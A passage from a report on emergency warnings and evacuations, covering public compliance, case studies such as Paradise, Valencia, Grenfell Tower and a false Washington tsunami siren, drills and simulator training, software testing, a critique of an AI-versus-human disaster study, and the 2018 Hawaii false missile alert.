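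The plan also depends on how many people obey. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know. If only 60 percent of those sent to the far exit go there, the system has to send 400 people for 240 to arrive. Goodrich and colleagues describe a resident evacuating by car who sees traffic on the official route in a navigation app and takes another road, which the fire may since have reached.

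Sometimes far more people evacuate than were told to. Two days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice applied to a few thousand people, but Cynthia Flynn's telephone survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that about 144,000 left. Planners call this a shadow evacuation. The extra cars can delay the people in the most danger, so a road plan that counts only people in the warning area may badly underestimate traffic.

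### People who cannot follow the instruction

A warning can fail at any stage for people its designers didn't consider. Lindell and Perry describe a 1987 tornado in Saragosa, Texas, where much of the population listened to Spanish-language radio and missed the warnings, which went out on an English-language station. In the pilot that accompanied the flood simulation, compliance among older adults and people with limited language skills was 18 percent below average. Interviews suggested that they had trouble understanding technical terms, finding a shelter and using web pages.

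Deaf and hard-of-hearing people need an alarm signal that can wake them. Bruck and Thomas (2007) tested alarms on sleeping adults with mild to moderately severe hearing loss. A low-pitched tone woke 92 percent of them, while the high-pitched tone of an ordinary smoke alarm woke 56 percent. Bed shakers woke about 80 percent and strobe lights 27 percent. A building owner who relies on strobe lights may comply with a rule but leave most of these residents asleep.

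Some people understand the instruction but can't carry it out. They may have no car, be unable to manage stairs or have nowhere to go. Parents may refuse to leave until they find their children. At Grenfell Tower in London in 2017, 15 of the 37 disabled residents died. Repeating "evacuate now" doesn't help people in this position, and if the warning gives a number to call, someone has to answer it.

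### What an operator can learn from the response

Cell broadcast works in one direction, so the sender doesn't know who received a message, let alone who read it. The operator has to infer the response from other signs. Door sensors and traffic counters can register movement within minutes, and Wagner suggests that robots in a building could count the people passing them to estimate how many are still inside. Calls to the emergency number can reveal quite quickly that people don't understand the message. Surveys are much better at showing why people acted as they did, but the results usually come weeks or months later.

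Early counts are difficult to interpret because of milling, the delay while people check a warning with others before acting. Suppose an officer orders 1,000 households to leave a valley, and past evacuations suggest that about 400 cars should pass the counter within 20 minutes. If no cars have passed after five minutes, that may be normal. If only 40 have passed after 20 minutes, something is probably wrong, but the officer can't tell from the count whether the message failed to arrive, people didn't believe it or a tree is blocking the road. To find out, the officer could have ten staff telephone two households each. If almost nobody has received the message, the county should send it another way. If residents have received it but don't believe it, they need better evidence, perhaps a photograph of the damaged dam.

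Before sending the instruction, the officer should therefore write down the expected numbers and decide what would count as too few. An AI system could compare the counts with that forecast and raise an alarm sooner than a busy officer would notice a shortfall. But heavy traffic doesn't mean that everyone has left the valley. The cars may belong to people from outside the warning area, and someone who can't get out of bed won't appear in any traffic count, so staff still have to check on the people registered as needing help.

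## Evacuations with late, wrong or outdated instructions

In three of the five emergencies below (Paradise, Valencia and west Altadena), people received instructions too late. At Grenfell Tower, people kept following advice that should have been withdrawn earlier, and on the Washington coast they fled from a hazard that didn't exist. People, not software, made the decisions in all five emergencies, so what automation would have changed is a matter of judgement.

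### Paradise, 8 November 2018

The Camp Fire killed 85 people in and around Paradise, a town of 26,000 on a ridge in northern California. In *A Case Study of the Camp Fire*, Maranghides, Link and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the evacuation for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government research agency. They used radio logs, emergency call recordings and discussions with dozens of first responders.

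| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:20 a.m. | The fire starts near Pulga, about seven miles from Paradise |
| 6:55 to 9:03 | Fire commanders request evacuations, area by area |
| 7:30 | The fire burns into Concow, four miles from where it started |
| 7:57 | The county sends its first batch of telephone warnings to Paradise |
| By 8:00 | Embers start spot fires in Paradise |
| About 8:40 | The main fire reaches the eastern side of town |
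| About 10:15 | Some residents lose mobile phone service |

The fire commander decided which areas to evacuate. Each request then went through the county's fire command centre to the sheriff and the town, who told the public. Until about 7:30, the fire reached places before the commander had requested their evacuation. For the next 70 minutes, the requests came at about the same time as the fire, and they came before it only after 8:40. Residents received the messages later than this, because these are the times of the commander's requests.

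One person at the sheriff's office sent the messages through CodeRED, a service that contacts people who have signed up. Fewer than half of Paradise's residents had signed up, according to FRONTLINE's *Ahead of Camp Fire Anniversary, New Details Emerge of Troubled Evacuation* (2019). Graham's *Paradise Revisited* (2026) puts the share at about a third. She also cites a Los Angeles Times investigation that found up to 60 percent of the alerts to registered users failed to connect. Some phones were off, some numbers were out of date, and the fire burned cables and mobile masts.

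If a third of the residents had registered and 40 percent of the alerts got through, about 13 percent of residents received one. A county grand jury found that 7,000 of the 52,000 people who evacuated the wider area received an alert, which is almost the same share. The match is partly luck, because the figures cover different areas. Registering more people would not have been enough, because even if everyone had registered, 60 percent of residents would still have received nothing if the same share of alerts had failed.

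People don't have to register to receive a cell broadcast. The sheriff's office says the staff member tried several times to send one through the federal gateway and learned only the next day that the messages hadn't gone out. OnSolve, the company behind CodeRED, told FRONTLINE it had no record of an attempt that day, although it can see only messages that users have saved. FEMA had no record either. Whichever account is right, the staff member needed a clear confirmation from the gateway, and an alarm if none arrived within a minute or so.

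The plan to evacuate Paradise in stages, using 14 zones, no longer suited the fire. According to figures from Maranghides and colleagues, evacuating only the three zones along Pentz Road would have put about 316 households on each outbound lane. But embers started 30 spot fires across the town before the main fire arrived, so the whole community had to leave at the same time, as NIST's *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations* explains. This put almost 1,600 households on each usable lane, and journeys that normally took 25 minutes took several hours.

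Software could have removed some of the delay by sending the commander's choice of zones straight to phones, but the commander would still have needed time to understand the fire. Even a warning at 6:20 would have reached eastern Paradise only two hours and 20 minutes before the main fire, and most of the evacuation took more than six hours. An earlier start would have shortened the evacuation, since fire later closed several roads. Art Botterell, a former state emergency official, told FRONTLINE it was almost impossible to know whether a phone alert would have improved the outcome.

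Of the people who died, 73 were still in their homes, and more than three-quarters were over 65 or had disabilities. Many may have needed someone to come and get them as well as a warning. Paradise has since installed 21 sirens that don't depend on registration or mobile service. The county also replaced CodeRED, but Graham reports that in January 2026 the new service had only about a quarter as many registered users as the old one.

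### Valencia, 29 October 2024

Floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The regional government could have reached phones across the province within minutes through ES-Alert, Spain's cell broadcast warning system, but it didn't send its first message until the evening.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:36 a.m. | The national weather agency issues a red warning for rain, its highest level |
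| About noon | The flow in the Poyo ravine reaches 264 cubic metres per second, and the region puts towns along it on flood alert |
| 4:13 p.m. | The flow has fallen below 30 |
| 5:00 p.m. | The region's emergency committee meets |
| 6:43 p.m. | The river authority reports by email that the flow is 1,686 |
| 8:11 p.m. | The region sends the phone warning |

By 8:11, water had been running through towns such as Paiporta for more than an hour, and many of the victims were already dead.

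Regional officials blame the river authority, which sent no email about the ravine between 4:13 and 6:43. The authority replies that its gauge readings were online throughout and that the region was responsible for warning the public. Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the deaths, has largely accepted the river authority's account. In 2025 she said the phone warning was late and its content was wrong. She named as suspects Salomé Pradas, the former regional minister responsible for emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, Pradas's former deputy for emergencies. Both deny wrongdoing, and Pradas has said the technical staff were responsible for the message. The judge's rulings are steps in a criminal investigation, not convictions.

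The region's president, Carlos Mazón, spent much of the afternoon at a lunch and reached the emergency centre after the warning had gone out. He denied responsibility for the delay and announced his resignation in November 2025.

The emergency committee spent part of its meeting discussing a dam that officials feared might fail and the wording of the message, which told people to avoid travelling in the province. It didn't tell people on the ground floor to go upstairs or warn them not to fetch their cars from underground garages, and many people died in these places. Sending the same message earlier would have kept some drivers off the roads but might have done little to protect people at home.

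A fixed rule based on the ravine's gauge would plausibly have helped a great deal. Officials could have agreed in advance on what flow was dangerous, and software could have sent "Go upstairs now" to the towns downstream when the gauge reached it. Even if the message had been triggered only by the reading in the 6:43 email, it would have gone out 88 minutes earlier than the actual warning. Going upstairs is so easy that the cost-loss rule justifies the instruction even when the probability of flooding is fairly low.

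The threshold would still have been hard to choose. A threshold set at the noon level would have triggered a warning for a surge that then subsided, and people might have taken the evening warning less seriously. The flood destroyed the gauge at about 7 p.m. If the software had treated missing readings as the end of the flood, it would have cancelled the warning just when people most needed it. A gauge that stops reporting while the water is rising should set off an alarm.

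### West Altadena, 7–8 January 2025

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:20 p.m. in the hills above Altadena, a community near Los Angeles. Before 7:30, the county ordered people in parts of east Altadena to leave. West of Lake Avenue, the first order came at about 3:25 a.m., when houses there were already burning. All but one of the 19 people who died in the fire were in west Altadena.

McChrystal Group, a consultancy that reviewed the response for the county, reported in September 2025 that no single failure explained the delay. It criticised outdated policies, unclear responsibility for evacuation decisions, staff shortages and weak communications. High winds had also grounded the aircraft that would normally show commanders where a fire was heading.

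Shortly before midnight, according to the consultants' report, a member of the fire department suggested evacuating the foothills as far west as La Cañada, which would have included west Altadena. The commanders said they didn't remember the suggestion. If they had ordered the evacuation at midnight, residents would have had more than three extra hours.

The fire department has said that extreme winds carried embers far ahead of the fire and made the fire's spread hard to predict. Residents reply that emergency calls and radio traffic reported flames west of Lake Avenue well before the evacuation order. In February 2026, California's attorney general opened a civil rights investigation into the response in west Altadena, a historically Black area. The investigation may produce evidence that the consultants didn't have, though opening it doesn't establish that there was discrimination.

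Faster delivery wouldn't have helped west Altadena, because nobody had selected its zones for evacuation. When a person must approve each message, a zone that everyone overlooks receives none, and the software has no failed message to report. Software could have helped more by comparing the addresses in emergency calls with the map of evacuated zones and raising an alarm when, say, three callers reported flames in a zone without an order. Another option is to require the command post to record a decision every half hour for each zone next to an evacuated one, even if the decision is to wait.

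Neither measure requires forecasting where the fire will go. But staff at a busy command post may dismiss one more alarm, and few emergency calls will come from an area where people are asleep or their phones don't work.

### Grenfell Tower, 14 June 2017

A fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread to most of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The standing advice to residents was to "stay put" if a fire started elsewhere in the building, unless heat or smoke reached their own flat.

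The advice to stay put assumes that the fire will stay in the flat where it starts. Fire-resistant walls, floors and doors should contain it long enough for firefighters to put it out, and the other residents are safer at home than on a smoky staircase. The assumption usually holds. The Local Government Association's *Fire Safety in Purpose-built Blocks of Flats* (2011) reports that England had more than 8,000 fires in such blocks in 2009–10, and that firefighters had to help more than five people evacuate in only 22 of them.

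A recent refurbishment had covered the outside of Grenfell Tower with panels containing polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The fire spread from the kitchen of one flat to the panels, climbed past the floors that should have stopped it, and entered other flats through the windows. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry described this sequence in its first report in 2019.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:54 a.m. | A resident reports the kitchen fire |
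| 1:09 | The fire breaks out into the panels and starts to climb |
| 1:27 | Flames reach the roof |
| 1:30 to 1:50 | The period in which, the inquiry concluded, commanders should have ordered an evacuation |
| 2:35 | The control room decides to tell callers to leave |
| 2:47 | A senior officer who has just taken command withdraws the advice at the scene |

Nobody who could change the advice to stay put at Grenfell Tower had all the information. Commanders outside could see the flames but knew little about what residents were telling the control room. By about 1:30 a.m., people near the top of the tower were calling for help. The staff who took their calls didn't know how far the fire had spread, and often assumed that firefighters would reach the callers. The brigade had not trained its commanders to recognise when a tower needed evacuating, and it had no plan for evacuating this one. Six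 people had died in a 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, where control room staff also told callers to stay. The Grenfell inquiry found that the brigade had not learned enough from that fire.

Telling everyone to leave was also risky. Firefighters were using the tower's only staircase, and smoke was entering it. The building had no general alarm or loudspeakers, so officials could pass on the new instruction only by telephone or in person.

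The Grenfell Tower inquiry concluded that an earlier evacuation would probably have saved lives. The Fire Brigades Union objected that it was unfair to criticise crews who had no training or procedure for abandoning the "stay put" advice. The inquiry also strongly criticised the brigade's preparation, so the two positions are closer than they may seem. Its final report in 2024 attributed much of the responsibility to earlier failures by successive governments, manufacturers who had misled their customers about fire safety, and the organisations behind the refurbishment.

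A fixed automatic rule might have prolonged the error. Its designers would probably have programmed it to give the advice that had been right in almost every earlier fire, and a voice system would have repeated that advice to every flat. A learned model could have made the same mistake, because its training data would have included very few fires like this one.

The procedure needed a clear condition for abandoning the "stay put" advice. For example, if callers on three or more floors reported smoke, software could raise an alarm and require the commander to confirm or withdraw the advice within five minutes. At Grenfell, the alarm would probably have gone off by about 1:30 a.m., an hour before the advice changed. The commander would still have had to judge whether people could survive going down the stairs.

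The inquiry also recommended that firefighters have a way to send an evacuation signal to all or part of a high-rise. Guidance for England now calls for such systems in new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. They let the commander send the signal quickly, but don't help the commander decide whether to send it.

### The Washington coast, 29 November 2026

On a Sunday evening, tsunami sirens sent people along the coast of Washington State to higher ground, although no tsunami was coming. The state is still reviewing what happened, so the causes below are provisional.

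A magnitude-7.4 earthquake struck Alaska's Aleutian Islands at 7:07 p.m., and the National Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning for part of Alaska. The Washington sirens started at about 7:25 and sounded on and off until about 7:50. At 8:03 the state announced that there was no tsunami threat. These times come from a resident's newsletter, seagullsentinal's *The Night the Sirens Sent Us Up the Hill*, and the official review may correct them.

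The Washington Emergency Management Division controls the statewide siren network, although counties can also activate their own sirens. According to *Washington State Tsunami Siren Network*, a presentation by Amos and Tappero, two of its staff, the division's rule is to activate the sirens only when Washington itself is under a tsunami warning. No such warning was in force when staff activated the sirens. In OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026), Karina Shagren, the division's spokesperson, said well-meaning staff saw the Alaskan warning and acted before they fully understood it.

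The division has since apologised without explaining how the error happened, according to Focal News' *Washington Emergency Management Apologizes for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026). KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026) reports that the division said it had acted out of caution. Staff may have misread which area the warning covered, or they may have known it was for Alaska and decided not to wait. The newsletter says that the tsunami centre was at first still assessing the rest of the West Coast. Sen, in *Tsunami sirens accidentally activated along Washington state coastline, prompting evacuations*, quotes a later update that said other Pacific coasts of the US and Canada faced no threat. The review will need to establish which of these messages staff had read when they activated the sirens.

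They almost certainly had time to call the tsunami centre and check. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake* describes state modelling of a much larger Alaskan earthquake, in which the waves take 3.5 to 4 hours to reach Washington's outer coast. A five-minute call would have taken less than 3 percent of that time.

The recorded siren message begins, "The National Weather Service has issued a tsunami warning". That warning was for Alaska. The message then says that anyone in a coastal area is at risk and must move to higher ground or inland, which was false in Washington. It doesn't give the warning area or an arrival time. Focal News quotes a mother in Hoquiam who believed she had ten minutes to reach high ground. A tsunami from the fault just off the coast could arrive within minutes, but people would feel that earthquake first.

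In Ocean Shores, a town of about 8,000, traffic came to a standstill. One resident told KIRO 7 she had heard of people driving the wrong way and fighting over space on the road. The newsletter's author describes a long but orderly line of cars, but lives farther south, so both accounts may be accurate. Amos and Tappero advise people to plan to evacuate on foot, even from a distant tsunami, so that the roads stay clear for emergency vehicles and people who need help.

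Some residents couldn't make out the siren's spoken message, and local officials couldn't explain it. An emergency official in Grays Harbor County, which includes Ocean Shores, said the county learned of the sirens when the public did. Large numbers of people called the emergency lines, and Pacific County didn't post its explanation until 9:18.

Residents also complained that nobody sent an all-clear to their phones. The Washington Military Department, which includes the emergency division, says the sirens will play a cancellation message once a tsunami warning has been cancelled. In this case there was no warning for Washington to cancel, so staff may have lacked a procedure for telling people that the sirens were wrong. Pacific County said there had been no information to gather because there was never a threat, but people waiting on a hill in the rain needed to be told that there was no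 threat.

A fixed rule would probably have done better than the staff. Tsunami warnings identify the areas they cover, so software could have found that Washington wasn't among them, then blocked the sirens or required a second officer to confirm. Requiring confirmation is safer than blocking because officers may someday need the sirens before a formal warning arrives.

A county official testing a phone app had earlier set off sirens in a neighbouring county. The state and the vendor then restricted the siren software to stop counties from activating one another's sirens, as Macon Telegraph's *State officials explain how false tsunami warning happened* reports. State staff could evidently still activate sirens along the whole coast without a warning for Washington.

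### What approval and fixed rules would have changed

| Case | Main error | If nobody acted | Likely effect of a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradise | Orders late or undelivered | No warning | Some people leave earlier, but roads still fill |
| Valencia | Warning late, instruction poor | No warning | Much earlier warning if the threshold is suitable |
| West Altadena | Order about eight hours after the east | No warning | Earlier order if the rule uses emergency calls |
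| Grenfell Tower | Advice kept too long | Old advice stays in force | A longer error unless the rule includes a condition for stopping |
| Washington coast | Order without a threat | No warning, which was correct | Sirens probably stay silent |

Human approval delayed a necessary warning in Valencia and let a false one through in Washington. Requiring a second officer's approval might have prevented the false siren warning in Washington, but a committee was already involved in Valencia, where another approval would only have added delay. The same authority can need safeguards against both errors. Los Angeles County ordered west Altadena to evacuate too late, and the next day its warning about another fire went to the whole county by mistake.

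Fixed rules look most useful in Valencia and Washington, where software could have tested a simple condition and the right instruction was fairly clear. At Grenfell, people were already following a fixed rule. That rule included no reliable way to detect that the building no longer met the rule's assumption, and automating the advice wouldn't have added one.

All these judgements benefit from hindsight. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than people who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The three-floor rule suggested for Grenfell also depends on hindsight, because it relies on a sign that turned out to matter. In Valencia, an official checking the ravine's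 flow at 4:13 p.m. would have seen it falling. The Washington decision is easier to criticise fairly, because the staff's own rule existed before that night.

In 2017, more than 180,000 people evacuated their homes after damage to the spillway of California's Oroville Dam, and the dam held. Whether the evacuation order was right depends on the risk officials could see when they gave it. If they had judged it only by the good outcome, they might have concluded that it was unnecessary and waited longer the next time.

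All five cases were chosen because something went wrong, which creates a further bias. Studying only disasters can't show how many unnecessary evacuations a proposed rule would have ordered. Suppose a rule would have sent an earlier warning in each of ten disasters, but would also have ordered 200 unnecessary evacuations over the same years. Fewer than 5 percent of its orders would have been right.

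These five cases also cannot show how often human approval works, because they leave out officers who ordered an evacuation in time or correctly decided against one. To compare a rule with its own officers, an authority could run the rule for several years without letting it send anything. The authority should record every disagreement between the rule and the officers, including those on days when no disaster followed.

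## What drills and simulations contribute

Real emergencies are too rare to give officers much practice or to show quickly how often a system fails. Drills and simulations can do both sooner, and mistakes in them usually do no harm. But a drill includes only the problems its planners thought of. Several false alerts in recent years also began as drills or tests.

### Four uses

Training the staff, testing the office and the software, and teaching the public each require a different exercise design and produce different evidence. Planners sometimes hope that one exercise will do all of these.

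| Use | Typical exercise | What planners can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train operators | Simulator sessions or short test cases | Whether a person decides correctly, and how fast | How that person will act when lives are at stake |
| Test the organisation | A drill with the control room, police and local officials | Whether calls, handovers and approvals work | Whether each individual is competent, since colleagues may cover for them |
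| Test the software | Thousands of recorded or invented inputs | How often it fails on those inputs | How often it will fail on inputs nobody included |
| Teach the public | An evacuation drill or a test message | Whether people recognise the signal and know the route | Whether they will believe a real warning |

These aims can conflict. If officers know that a drill starts at ten o'clock, they will be at their desks, so planners can't measure how quickly they respond at night. A surprise drill can measure that, but someone may mistake it for a real emergency.

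### Reactor simulators

Nuclear operators train in copies of their control rooms, connected to a computer model of the plant. The President's Commission found that the simulator used to train Three Mile Island's operators could not reproduce the combination of falling coolant pressure and rising water level in the pressuriser that misled them in 1979. American operators now generally train on simulators that match their own plant.

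Under NRC rules, licensed operators must requalify in cycles of no more than two years. They take a written examination each cycle and a yearly operating test that includes simulator scenarios.

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* guides how examiners choose scenarios. They typically combine two to four abnormal events, such as a failed sensor, with one or two major accidents. They also add a fault after the crew starts the emergency procedures, so the crew can't pass just by following a familiar sequence.

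Before the test, examiners designate some actions as critical tasks. Each task must matter for safety, have a cue the crew can notice, have a limit examiners can measure, and produce an effect the crew can see. One might be starting an emergency cooling pump before the core exit reaches 1,200°F. Examiners also assess how the crew diagnoses events, uses procedures and communicates. A crew that fails must retrain and pass another test before returning to licensed work.

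Practice on standard accidents prepares crews less well for unusual ones. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) describes how 14 licensed crews handled a leak inside a steam generator on a research simulator in Norway. In the standard version, 13 crews found and isolated the leak within the 20-minute limit. In a harder version, a second break hid the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak, and only seven crews met a 25-minute limit.

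An alerting authority could use critical tasks too, such as "send the evacuation order within ten minutes of the second gauge reading". It would also need some scenarios in which the usual clue is missing.

### Whether drills work, and for how long

The clearest evidence on drills comes from skills that researchers can measure directly. Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills*, randomly assigned 244 health workers to practise resuscitation on a manikin at different intervals. After a year, 58 percent of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26 percent of those who practised every three months and 15 percent of those who practised once a year.

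*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had just after training, and performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones. The paper did not test duty officers, but its results are a reason to doubt that one large exercise a year is enough, especially if software does the officers' routine work the rest of the time.

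Evidence about real evacuations is weaker, because researchers can't assign some buildings to have drills and then wait for a disaster. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the owners introduced regular fire drills and improved the stairwell lighting. Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005) found in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* that people in the north tower typically started leaving within three to five minutes of the attack on 11 September 2001, much sooner than people in either tower had in 1993.

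The drills may have contributed to that improvement, but the 2001 attack was also a much more obvious emergency. Two-thirds of the occupants had taken part in a drill during the previous year. But drills that end in the corridor don't give people practice in going down the stairs, and more than half of the survivors had never used the building's stairs before that day.

The evidence on exercises for organisations has a similar gap. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues found in *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (2017) that participants often reported more knowledge and confidence afterwards, but that few studies had measured performance in a later emergency.

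Test messages teach the public even less about what to do. CNN's *‘This is only a test’* (2026) describes the American test of 17 November 2026, which went out on radio and television but not on phones. The message said, "No action is required by the public." An official said the test went smoothly, but that is evidence only of delivery, because the correct response was to do nothing. When India sent a test to phones across the country in May 2026, a few people posted on social media that they thought they had been hacked or that an earthquake had struck, according to ETV Bharat's *'Mini Heart Attack'* (2026). These posts don't show how common the reaction was, but they suggest that the advance publicity missed some recipients.

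### Practising how to overrule the software

In an ordinary drill, the software recommends the right action and the officer approves it. Repeating this may strengthen automation bias. The drill suggested below uses an isolated copy of a flood warning system to give an officer practice in rejecting a recommendation, taking over and correcting a mistake. It is based on the evidence in this report, but nobody has tested it.

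| Minute | What happens | What the officer should do | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software recommends evacuating two zones because one gauge reads 4.6 metres, but a camera and an upstream gauge show normal water | Check a source other than the faulty gauge and reject the recommendation | Which source the officer used, and how long it took |
| 15 | The river really starts to rise, and the software stops responding halfway through its draft | Choose the zones on a map, write the message and send it through the backup system | Time until the message leaves, and any missing streets |
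| 30 | A colleague reports that the message names a closed bridge as the way out | Send a correction through the same channels, naming the safe route | Time until the correction leaves, and whether it says what people already on the road should do |

The software's recommendation should be right in many of the drills. Otherwise officers will learn that it is always wrong in exercises and that rejecting everything is the safest way to pass. Mixing real and false warnings also lets the authority estimate r, the share of false warnings that its officers stop, and m, the share of real warnings that they stop.

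Observers should write down the right answers before the drill so that hindsight doesn't affect the grading. Everyone needs an agreed phrase that stops the exercise if a real emergency begins. By analogy with the resuscitation study, practicing one part of the drill in a short monthly session may be more useful than running the whole drill once a year.

### Testing the software

Engineers can test software with far more emergencies than a crew could practise. The simplest method is to replay the data from a past incident. For example, a corrected version of ShakeAlert should issue no warning when given the bad data that USGS found behind the false alert of December 2025. Engineers should then simulate the same error at other stations, because a program that rejects only the original pattern could still issue a false alert when similar bad data comes from elsewhere.

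Simulations also need to replay real earthquakes, because software that never issues a warning would pass every test for false alerts. The magnitude-7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in 2024 is a good choice because few stations were near it. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* examines how each algorithm and the data network performed in that earthquake. Testing components separately can reveal that one has failed even when the final warning happens to be right.

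Next, engineers can inject faults into good data by freezing, delaying or deleting a reading, adding noise, or making several sensors fail together. In the reactor example, they would freeze the temperature signal at 650°F and check whether the automated procedure prompted an operator for help or switched to the wrong procedure. They should decide in advance what the software should do, because with some faults the best it can do is alert an operator.

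Ten conditions that can each be normal or abnormal produce 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen test runs can cover every pairing of states for any two conditions, and 12 can cover every combination of states for any three. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that none of the failures it examined required more than six conditions at once. The paper examined ordinary software, so an emergency system could still have a fault that requires seven.

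**A clean test record** limits the possible failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

As with the AI drafts discussed earlier, 300 trials without a failure let engineers rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 such trials. Testing people also takes many trials. Confirming that an officer blocks fewer than 1 in 500 real alerts, the maximum allowed in the dam example, would take about 1,500 test cases without a mistake.

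The trials also have to be independent and representative. Three hundred slightly altered copies of one flood are closer to one trial than to 300. Time is a better unit than the number of earthquakes for measuring false alerts, because a false alert can happen on any quiet day. ShakeAlert issued more than 170 real alerts before its first completely false one, which suggests an upper bound of about 1.8 percent on the false-alert rate per earthquake. But about six years without a false alert was still compatible with one every two years.

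Small earthquakes provide many more trials. According to ShakeAlert, its software produces summaries for earthquakes below magnitude 4.0 to test its readiness, but staff generally don't review them for accuracy. Comparing these summaries automatically with the earthquake catalogue could reveal faults early, but little about how the software handles a magnitude-7 earthquake.

Engineers have to repeat the tests whenever the software changes. In March 2021, the National Weather Service's Kansas City office correctly coded a tornado warning as a test, but phones across Missouri and Kansas received it as a real one. The agency blamed code it had installed the week before, according to FOX4's *National Weather Service explains what went wrong with tornado warning text alert*.

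### An AI system compared with 61 people

Simulated tasks can also make AI look more capable than the evidence supports. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) report that their AI system was 38.93 percent more accurate than human operators. This is a relative difference. The system was right 88 percent of the time and the operators 63.34 percent, a gap of about 25 percentage points.

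The "human operators" were 61 people whom the researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts. Thirty had volunteered in disasters, 19 were disaster victims, and only 12 were "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief. The stakeholders scored 65 percent and the victims 66 percent, which suggests that professional experience was of little use in the task.

The participants judged social media posts and satellite and drone images, deciding, for example, whether a post was informative or a building was damaged. An answer was correct if it matched the label in the dataset. The researchers had simplified these labels inconsistently, counting minor damage in satellite images as "major damage" but minor damage to buildings in drone images as "no damage". The AI had trained on thousands of examples with these labels, while the people had a short tutorial, so a person could describe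 a picture sensibly and still be marked wrong.

Participants could also give up a point to ask for more data, but the software then showed them a different random item instead of more information about the same one. People used this option about 10 percent of the time, and the trained AI never did. In a real emergency, asking for a second reading from the same river is often the best decision.

Dcruz and colleagues compared the AI with people who worked alone and couldn't see its suggestions, so their study provides no evidence about human oversight. Most of the AI's advantage came from its image and text classifiers, whose top answer alone was right 82 percent of the time. The reported scores also conflict. The paper states that 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios earned the maximum score of 5, on a scale from −5 to 5, but gives an average of 1.4. Even if every other scenario had scored −5, the average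 would have been about 4.6.

The task didn't involve questioning residents, watching roads fill with cars or sending an evacuation order. At most, the study supports the claim that trained classifiers reproduce these labels better than people with little training, which doesn't justify letting AI decide who should evacuate.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

The false missile alert in Hawaii began as a drill for the staff who send warnings. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation of the FCC's preliminary findings, gives the fullest account of that morning.

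Hawaii's emergency management agency had been practising for a missile attack for months, often without warning the officers. The midnight shift had already completed one drill that night when its supervisor decided to run another, unannounced, as the day shift took over, because a shift change is a difficult time to respond. He told the incoming supervisor, who thought the drill was only for the midnight staff and so wasn't there to supervise it.

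| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 a.m. | The midnight supervisor calls the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and plays a recording |
| 8:07 | An officer sends a live missile alert to phones, radio and television |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel further transmission |
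| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:30 | Staff call FEMA to confirm which type of message to use for a correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction to phones, radio and television |

The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, it departed from the drill script and used the wording of a real alert, including "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it on a speakerphone, and the one at the alert terminal said he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise".

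The operator chose the live missile template from a menu that also contained the test templates. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" It displayed the same prompt before a test and didn't show the alert's text again. He clicked "yes", and nobody else had to approve the alert.

The officer refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, so at first they couldn't tell whether he had thought the attack was real or had picked the wrong template. The final report accepted that he had thought it was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. This matters because separating the test and live systems wouldn't have stopped an officer who meant to send a live alert. A second officer probably would have stopped him, as the Senate Commerce Committee points out, since he was the only one who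 believed in the attack.

The agency knew about the mistake within two minutes but took another 36 to correct it through the same channels. The cancellation at 8:12 didn't send anyone a message saying they were safe. The agency had no plan or template for a false alert. Staff spent about 15 minutes contacting county agencies and broadcasters, and incoming calls jammed the phone lines. The governor said he couldn't share the correction on Twitter sooner because he didn't know his password. Getting FEMA's advice took only 45 seconds once staff reached the right person, but the correction went out 14 minutes after an official started writing it.

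### Pickering and the ShakeOut test

Two years later, an officer in Ontario mistook the live alert system for the training system, the mistake investigators had first suspected in Hawaii. At every shift change, duty officers at the province's emergency centre logged in to the live system to check their access, then logged out and practised on the training system. On 12 January 2020, the officer, believing he or she had switched systems, selected a message about the Pickering nuclear plant. It went out to the public across Ontario at 7:23 a.m.

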